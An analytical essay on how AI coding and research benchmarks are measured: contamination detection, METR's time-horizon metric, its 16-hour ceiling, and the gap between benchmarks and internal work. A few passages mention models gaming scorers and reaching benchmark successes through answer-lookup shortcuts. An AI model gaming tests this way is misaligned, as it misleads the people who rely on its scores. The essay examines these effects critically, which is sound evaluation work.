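Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so they have to infer contamination from its behaviour. They have four main ways of doing so.

Researchers can write a new test that closely matches the old one and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. Human solvers completed an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was not noticeably harder.

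Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k, but the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores dropped had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

A parallel test can miss contamination in a strong model, because a model that can already solve the problems may score no higher even if it has seen every answer. Zhang and colleagues thought this was the more likely explanation for the frontier results. It is also hard to match the difficulty of two tests exactly, and a small mismatch can hide a drop in scores or create one.

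Later studies have changed the wording or context of existing questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When the questions referred to their subject indirectly, accuracy in law and ethics fell by 20 percentage points on average. Some of that drop may come from the indirect wording being harder to understand. The method also seems to have missed some recall in DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy barely fell, although it had the highest rate of partial recall when the researchers asked models to fill in hidden parts of the questions.

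In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. Renaming had the largest effect, while rewording the reports made almost no difference.

Unfamiliar names might lower scores simply by making the tasks harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 tasks created after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It scored 17.27% with or without the changes. This is only weak evidence that renaming doesn't make tasks harder, because the model solved just 19 tasks in each version. It had lost about a quarter of its score on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would have been four or five tasks. Renaming also takes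 away the benefit of some legitimate knowledge, since a human programmer who knows Django well would be slower in a disguised version of it.

One way to check whether a model is reproducing known answers is to question it, as OpenAI did with the three models. Another is to look for copied text in its work. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests models on building programs from a specification and measures the share of 12-token sequences in their code that also appear in the original program. For Claude Fable 5, the share exceeded half on 30 tasks and three quarters on 13. For eight other models, it did not exceed half on any task.

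*SWE Atlas* (2026) found little similarity between models' solutions and the published ones, but acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination. A model could remember where the fault is and write its own fix. A correct answer may also be a good guess rather than a remembered one. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files outside it.

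Other detectors use the probability a model assigns to the test's text, but many companies do not reveal those probabilities. Even with access to them, detection can fail. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) deliberately trained models on half the questions in each benchmark and tried ten detection methods. It found that later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, can conceal the contamination.

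**Comparison by date.** A model cannot have trained on problems created after its training data was collected, so a sharp fall in its scores on those problems suggests contamination. Jimenez and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 and found that most models did about as well on tasks from before that year as on later ones. But the models were solving fewer than 5% of the tasks, which left little room for a difference to appear. Newer tasks may also be harder or easier for unrelated reasons, and later models may have trained on them.

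### Does contamination distort the trend?

One defence of benchmarks with leaked answers is that contamination affects the level of scores more than the trend. If every model has seen the same public code, all their scores rise by a similar amount, and the improvement from one generation to the next is still real.

This is plausible for large changes over long periods. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 48 percentage points between August 2024 and February 2026, much more than any drop Chen and colleagues measured. But Chen and colleagues did not test the highest-scoring models, and their changes could not remove every kind of memory.

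The defence is much weaker for small differences. SWE-bench Verified scores rose by only six points in the six months before OpenAI's statement, and contamination could plausibly account for a change that small. Contamination also boosts some models more than others. On the same 500 tasks, Chen and colleagues' changes lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score by 6.0 points and GPT-5.4-mini's by 11.2. GPT-5.4-mini was 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 before the changes and 0.6 points behind it afterwards. Both gaps are too small to rank the two models with confidence, but the reversal shows how unreliable a close ranking is on a test with leaked answers.

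Gaming can distort even a large trend if newer models are better at finding shortcuts. SWE-bench Pro scores rose by 57 points in eight months. If a model scored 80% and 63% of its successes came from looking up the answer, it would have solved only about 30% of the tasks itself. That is a pessimistic estimate of its ability, since it could probably have solved some of the others without looking up the answer. Running old and new models on the same private tasks, with the shortcuts closed, would give a better estimate. Pigott's benchmark could do this, but the results published so far cover only recent models.

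## METR's time horizon and its 16-hour ceiling

Even a coding test with sound grading and no leaked answers gives only a percentage, which makes it hard to tell how much of a person's work a model could take over. In 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, proposed a more intuitive unit called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, as estimated from a fitted curve. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates became one of the best-known pieces of evidence about AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the chart influenced campaigners for slower AI development, including Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

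### From test runs to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97, mostly software problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, each rated at a fixed eight hours. The researchers wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less and give weak early models something to pass. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

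METR then paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and timed them. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no usable human time for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

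The models attempt the same tasks inside a scaffold. Each model attempted each task about eight times in the original study, and does so six times under METR's current procedure. Every run counts as a pass or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is based on what people achieved. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for signs that the model gamed the scorer.

For each model, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the task's length rises:

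p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, since each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β). METR uses the values of h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures.

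METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives the average slope on the original tasks as roughly 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes should pass about 65% of tasks that take people 160 minutes and 35% of those that take 640. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the model's 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings below 320 minutes, or 320/2^2.31, which is about 65 minutes. This is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

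A model with a 50% chance of success at its time horizon can still pass some tasks of that length every time and fail others every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about two and a quarter hours, always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs of the same task therefore add less information than the same number of independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have the same result every time, whereas in METR's data 83% do.

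### From two seconds to twelve hours

The horizons in the 2025 paper ranged from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The horizon of frontier models had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and got a central estimate of mid-2029 for a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours). They also saw signs of faster growth since 2024, which would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026, but they based that estimate on only seven frontier models.

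By the end of 2025 the best models were passing so many of METR's tasks that it needed longer ones. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

The table gives the horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals, for four models under both versions.

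| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. Since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused its old figures for the earliest models instead of retesting them. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the originals. The change from 165 to 131 days is therefore partly a result of which tasks METR added, and it does not show that AI progress had sped up.

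Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours, but later thought that forecast much too conservative.

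On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Cotra's January forecast was therefore for a horizon that the suite could not measure reliably. METR also listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models for which it had not published a horizon.

### Why the measure stops at 16 hours

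Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50% requires tasks that the model fails. If it passes most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the fitted curve.

A simplified example shows how large the problem is. Suppose each of the 31 long tasks takes a person exactly 12 hours, and the slope is 0.6. A model that passes 28 of them has 28-to-3 odds of success, which puts its 50% horizon 3.7 doublings above 12 hours, at about 160 hours. With 29 passes, the horizon rises to about 260 hours. With 30 it is about 610 hours, and with 31 it is infinite. The slope matters just as much. If it were 1, the model with 28 passes would have a horizon of about 56 hours. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so no result on the suite could show which of these figures is right.

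METR's actual fit also includes the shorter tasks, but this causes another problem. Alexander Barry explains in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR, that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When Barry changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to nine. The same change hardly affected weaker models, because they had failed enough long tasks to determine the curve's position.

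Other benchmarks have this problem too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, METR found that the strongest models did almost as well on questions that take people longer as on quicker ones, so the fit could not produce a meaningful horizon. As a benchmark saturates, percentage scores bunch together near the maximum, but time horizons can look far apart because a few extra passes add many hours to the estimate. A reader who ignores the confidence intervals may mistake this for a burst of progress.

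### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a human would take to do a task. A model with a 12-hour horizon does not necessarily work for 12 hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human. METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

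The people METR times are also new to the project. They get the same instructions as the agents and no background knowledge. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work for a new freelancer than for an established employee, who might do the same job in about an hour.

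Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, listed other misreadings in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January note for METR (2026). One is that people can hand a model any task shorter than its horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and the horizon at that reliability is much shorter. In the earlier example, the formula would put the 99% horizon at about a minute and a half, but that figure is also an extrapolation, this time at the easy end of the curve. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of lengths. Almost none could be faulty, because if 2% of the tasks were impossible, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

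Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can automate. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to fix.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and an automatic scorer, and none requires going back and forth with a manager. Models did worse on the messier tasks in the suite, such as those where the agent had to find information it hadn't been given, but they improved on these at about the same rate as on the tidier ones. On SWE-bench Verified, which is also scored automatically, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated horizons far exceed what OpenAI's and Google's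 internal data show.

### Horizons outside software

Nearly all the tasks concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity. To see whether other abilities grew the same way, METR applied the method in July 2025 to published results from nine benchmarks. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

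Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR Graph*, doubts that these comparisons support the original result. He points out in a comment published by Transformer that many of the human times were guesses, that the tasks were just as artificial, and that AI companies train their models hard for all of these benchmarks. The results could therefore share errors. The objection is fair, and METR itself calls the individual estimates noisy. But the differences between domains are harder to explain as errors, because they come from the same method and reach a factor of up to 100. They are a good reason to name the kind of task when describing a model as having "a 12-hour horizon".

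Time horizons don't work in some domains, because task length does not predict difficulty. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, probably because a longer video does not require more steps of reasoning. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, one model's success was unrelated to how much the client had paid, although pay should roughly track the hours involved. Kwa says he still does not know why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which computes horizons for a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, finds them useful for ranking models but describes them as summaries of a particular benchmark. The curve used to compute them is a convenient fit and is not based on a theory of how models reason.

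### How many tasks the trend rests on

In December 2025, the pseudonymous writer shash42 pointed out in a widely read LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, that almost all of that year's frontier progress had taken place between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, even if it had no interest in METR's chart.

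METR accepts much of this. Kwa considers the small number of tasks one of the main limitations, and Barry calls the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of version 1.1, gives a partial check on their effect. For most models this changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, which tests optimisation, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. The drop is therefore better evidence of how much a handful of tasks can matter than of cheating.

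shash42 also suspected that the S-shaped curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically. Replies to the post tested this. A METR employee fitted a much cruder curve and still got exponential growth, with larger errors. Another commenter estimated success separately at each task length, without assuming any overall curve, and found wider intervals but a similar trend.

The METR employee's explanation of the trend is that task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores have risen by similar amounts each year, so steady gains in score become exponential gains in hours. A third commenter on shash42's post illustrated this with three scores: o3 passed 66% of the suite, GPT-5 70% and Opus 4.5 75%. In hours, Opus 4.5 comes out at about twice GPT-5 and three times o3, while the raw percentages make the same year's progress look slow. The best argument for using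 hours is that, unlike percentages, they have a meaning outside the test. But "exponential" describes progress in hours of human work, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable.

### Is each doubling worth the same?

METR's formula assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and log time with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. One of their two models also uses item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, to estimate how hard each task is for AI.

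The spline is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a three-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

The researchers compared the curves by fitting each one to some families of tasks and using it to predict results on the rest. Their models were more accurate than METR's approach on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models the curves nearly coincide, so the study gives little reason to revise recent horizons. But it suggests caution about longer tasks, because difficulty might level off again or rise steeply somewhere beyond 30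 hours, and a straight line fitted to shorter tasks would not show either change.

Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into time, their rescaled results were almost identical to METR's. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on these tasks than of time horizons as METR defines them.

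### Errors in the human times

The original method treats each task's length as exact, although it often comes from only one or two people's attempts or from a researcher's estimate. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Some tasks are rated among the longest partly because their lengths were overestimated, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models. Barry's rough correction lowers the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

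METR leaves out failed attempts, which causes an error in the opposite direction. If three people give up on a task and a fourth finishes it in two hours, the task counts as two hours long. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so the true correction is probably smaller. The two errors may partly offset each other.

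ErnestScribbler also calculated the effect of a consistent bias in the human times. A bias as large as the normal variation between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a published horizon of 12 hours could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Human failures also affect what counts as matching people. The professionals METR hired succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore estimates the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than human professionals. By that measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's 50% measure over the same period. But if many people failed for irrelevant reasons, the comparison understates human reliability and makes models look more impressive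 than they are, so the 1.9-month figure deserves little weight.

The 80% horizons are less certain than the 50% ones. Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), argued that METR had overstated them roughly tenfold by neglecting how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR researchers replied that their method already reflects this variation, and Moss withdrew part of the criticism, but the estimates still differed. For Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's was about five. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got figures about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss's were low because Moss had treated the researchers' guesses about task length as measured times. Estimates this far apart are little help to anyone who needs to know which tasks a model can do fairly reliably.

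### What can still be concluded

The rate of growth is much better established than any single horizon. If every horizon were wrong by the same factor, the line on the chart would move up or down without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. Moss's model, which differs from METR's in several ways, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, nearly identical to version 1.1's. Kwa says that the slope was always the main result and that any particular model's horizon mattered less.

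The agreement among these reanalyses rules out many statistical mistakes, but because they all use METR's tasks and runs, it cannot show that the tasks represent software work in general. Within those limits, it is reasonable to conclude that the length of well-specified software tasks that AI can do grew exponentially from 2019 until early 2026, doubling about every seven months or faster.

It is less certain whether growth accelerated. Recent horizons depend most heavily on the longest tasks, and for most of those the human completion times are estimated, not measured. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that a consistent error in those estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that can't be checked with the public data. If it did, the long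 tasks would take an average professional even longer, and true growth would be faster than the chart suggests.

Time horizon estimates are too uncertain to support close comparisons between models. When Opus 4.5's official horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

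Long-range forecasts are weaker still. Moss fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 data, and all four fit about equally well. With steady exponential growth, models would reach a one-month horizon in September 2028, and with one form of accelerating growth they would reach it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years of human work, which some forecasters use as a marker for fully automated programming, the two dates are July 2032 and December 2029. A third curve levels off and almost never reaches either point. The meaning of a horizon of several years is also unclear, since people rarely work alone on a project for that long and METR's suite includes no teamwork.

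The 228 tasks could no longer measure stronger models accurately enough to tell these curves apart. In November 2026, METR published results from a new task suite in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended.

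## Long, open-ended work: METR's new tasks and OpenAI's internal records

METR's old suite could not measure the best models because they failed too few of its tasks. For their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues used a new suite, TH2, with tasks that would take a person up to about 200 hours, or five working weeks. METR also tested models on work that no program can score, such as designing an evaluation. On 18 November, OpenAI had published records of how often its coding agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. The two releases give very different impressions of how much an agent can do alone.

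### Tasks of up to 200 hours

Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizon of frontier models was doubling every 3.6 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. The January version of the suite had given a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days), which is inside the new interval, so the update does not show that progress has sped up. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

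The width of the interval matters for forecasts. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of ten in a year. At the two ends of the interval, it grows by a factor of 5.5 or 52. In a year, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 220 hours in the slow case and about 2,100 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, in the fast one.

Only three of the new tasks had formal human baselines, so METR had to estimate how hard the others were. Timing people on such long tasks takes a lot of labor. The human attempts behind METR's original paper took 2,529 hours in total, enough for only about a dozen attempts at a 200-hour task.

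A uniform error in METR's estimates of task length would not affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. Suppose the estimates are right for ten-hour tasks, but tasks estimated at 200 hours really take 100. At the published rate, the measured horizon would rise from 10 to 200 hours in about 16 months. The true horizon would rise from 10 to 100 hours in that time, doubling every 4.7 months.

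Models also did worse on the costlier tasks, so task length alone does not determine performance. The new suite may not stay reliable for long. The old one became unreliable at 16 hours, about half the length of its longest task. If TH2 becomes unreliable at the same proportion, its limit is about 107 hours, and the successor to a model with a 40-hour horizon today would reach that limit in about five months.

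### Work that no program can score

AI companies have used reinforcement learning to make models much better at coding and mathematics, where it works well because a program can check the answers. Newsroom America, summarizing coverage by MIT Technology Review, explains that the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Progress on checkable tasks might therefore carry over only partly to other parts of research.

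METR looked for evidence of this in two kinds of work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

These results are harder to interpret without an automatic scorer. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used both a set of rated conceptual arguments and Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Speedrun entries can be timed, but the only standard for the arguments is human raters' opinions, so a model can lose points by disagreeing with raters who are wrong. The evaluation designs have a similar problem, since METR's staff know what METR needs but another organisation might have judged the same designs differently.

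Newsroom America also reports that Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If this and the finding that no design was useful are both right, the bar must have been lower than usefulness to METR. The change in grades suggests that models are improving at work that needs judgment, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

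In an earlier test, in June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task. The model showed poor judgment, choosing bad measures of success and prioritizing the wrong information. It could not have made the first mistake on most benchmarks, because the task writer has already chosen the measure.

### OpenAI's record of delegated work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers tasks that researchers gave to coding agents as part of their jobs. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 23% without help in March and 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) treats the October figure as a sign that AI development could speed up.

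Success rates varied widely around the 46% average, depending on the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs a trained model.

The rise from 23% to 46% multiplies the odds of success by 2.85. With the slope of 0.6 that METR found on its original tasks, that equals 1.75 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every four months. By this rough calculation, OpenAI's agents were improving on real research tasks about as fast as frontier models were on METR's tasks. The calculation assumes that researchers delegated the same kinds of task in October as in March, which they probably did not.

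### Why the choice of tasks matters

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they have little reason to delegate one if they expect the agent to fail or if explaining it would take longer than doing it themselves. The agents' success rate on delegated tasks is therefore probably higher than it would be on all of the researchers' work.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. As researchers learn which tasks suit an agent, the success rate can rise even if the agent stays the same. But researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder work, and then the success rate understates the improvement. OpenAI gave some evidence of harder work in a September report in the same series, which said that agents were handling "increasingly complex tasks" and succeeding at them more often.

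The effect can be large. Agents succeed at training-run checks 79% of the time and at complex inference coding 25% of the time. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, in equal numbers, the overall success rate would be 52%. With no change in the agents' ability, the rate would fall to 41% if coding grew to 70% of the tasks, and rise to 63% if checks grew to 70%.

Looking only at tasks of two to four hours reduces this problem, but that range still includes different kinds of work, since a check and a coding task can both take three hours. OpenAI could reduce it further by giving each new model the same set of old tasks, or by drawing tasks at random from researchers' plans before anyone decides what to delegate.

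OpenAI is trying to build an automated researcher, so it has an interest in showing progress towards one, but the results it has reported are not especially flattering. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier to do and to check. OpenAI had said in September that its agents could do the work of a research intern, including some well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days.

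### Naam's factors of 33 and 41

The writer Ramez Naam argues that the difference between benchmarks and real work is enormous. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates that models' benchmark horizons are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

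For the benchmark side of these ratios, Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a METR horizon instead of using one that METR measured. The result depends on that conversion, on METR's uncertain 80% horizons, and on whose working time each organisation counts.

The conversion seems reasonable for the smaller ratios. If Naam used the same internal figures for them, the benchmark horizons at 80% success are 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model and 6.2 hours for Google's. On METR's original tasks, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so the equivalent 50% horizons are a little over 30 hours, close to the working week reported for METR's new suite. The 26.7-hour estimate would imply a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, over three times that working week. The factors of 133 and 177 are therefore probably much too high.

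METR's 80% horizons are disputed. Errors as large as the gaps between rival estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 would change the factor of 33 to about 4 or 66. METR (2026) estimated in its March note on modelling assumptions that correcting for errors in task lengths might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though it could not rule out anything from zero to 50%. That correction would slightly widen Naam's gap.

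The difference in working time probably matters most. OpenAI's figures are for researchers, who presumably know their own code and experiments, whereas METR times newcomers. In a comparison METR ran, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff. If a similar difference applies here, adjusting for it would reduce the factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. The adjustment is rough because the comparison covered only a few repairs in METR's own code, but it could account for most of the gap even if both METR's and OpenAI's results are correct.

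### What else could explain the gap

METR says such gaps arise because a horizon applies to particular kinds of task, and it warns that horizons can differ by orders of magnitude from one kind of work to another. Naam largely agrees about the cause. Benchmark makers need tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, so they tend to choose clear-cut problems over the messier ones people face at work.

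METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured part of this effect directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% (±19 percentage points) of a set of software tasks, but when reviewers checked a subset of its work by hand, they found none of it ready to merge. They looked for missing tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and code that would be hard to maintain, as well as faults in the code's main function. The model is old and the sample was small, but today's automatic tests still don't check many of these things, which a researcher who wants to use the code can't ignore.

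In a trial outside the AI companies, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Naam also considers three objections to the comparison. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. GPT-6 Astra's record mathematics score of 170, as Lee reports, helps put its overall score two points above its software score. METR's suite consists mostly of software tasks, so using the overall score could make Astra's converted horizon too long. The error is probably small compared with a factor of 33, which is about five doublings. GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra came out about a year apart and differ by 16 ECI points. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months over that year, one doubling corresponds to about five points, and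 two extra points would lengthen the horizon by about a third.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little Anthropic data to test this, and criticizes the company for publishing less than OpenAI. Anthropic also redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On public software benchmarks, however, Claude Fable 5.1 leads Astra by only three points, which is less than one doubling. A lead that small would not close the gap, though Anthropic's agents could still do better at real research than their public scores suggest.

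The most serious of the three is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow, or for an analysis of data that nobody saved. Such tasks lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

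OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of tasks that take a researcher 12 minutes and 46% of those that take 170 minutes, roughly the middle of the two-to-four-hour range. A curve through those two points reaches 50% at a little over two hours. The 50% horizon is then about 11 times the 80% horizon, compared with about five times on METR's original tasks. Agents must therefore be failing many short tasks for reasons mostly unrelated to their length. At 50% success, Naam's factor of 33 would fall to about 15.

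Naam says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Yet the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Impossible tasks may also help to explain this difference, since better models could solve more of the long tasks but do little better on short ones that are impossible or badly explained. Failures on short tasks still matter to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, whatever their cause.

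### From more code to more software

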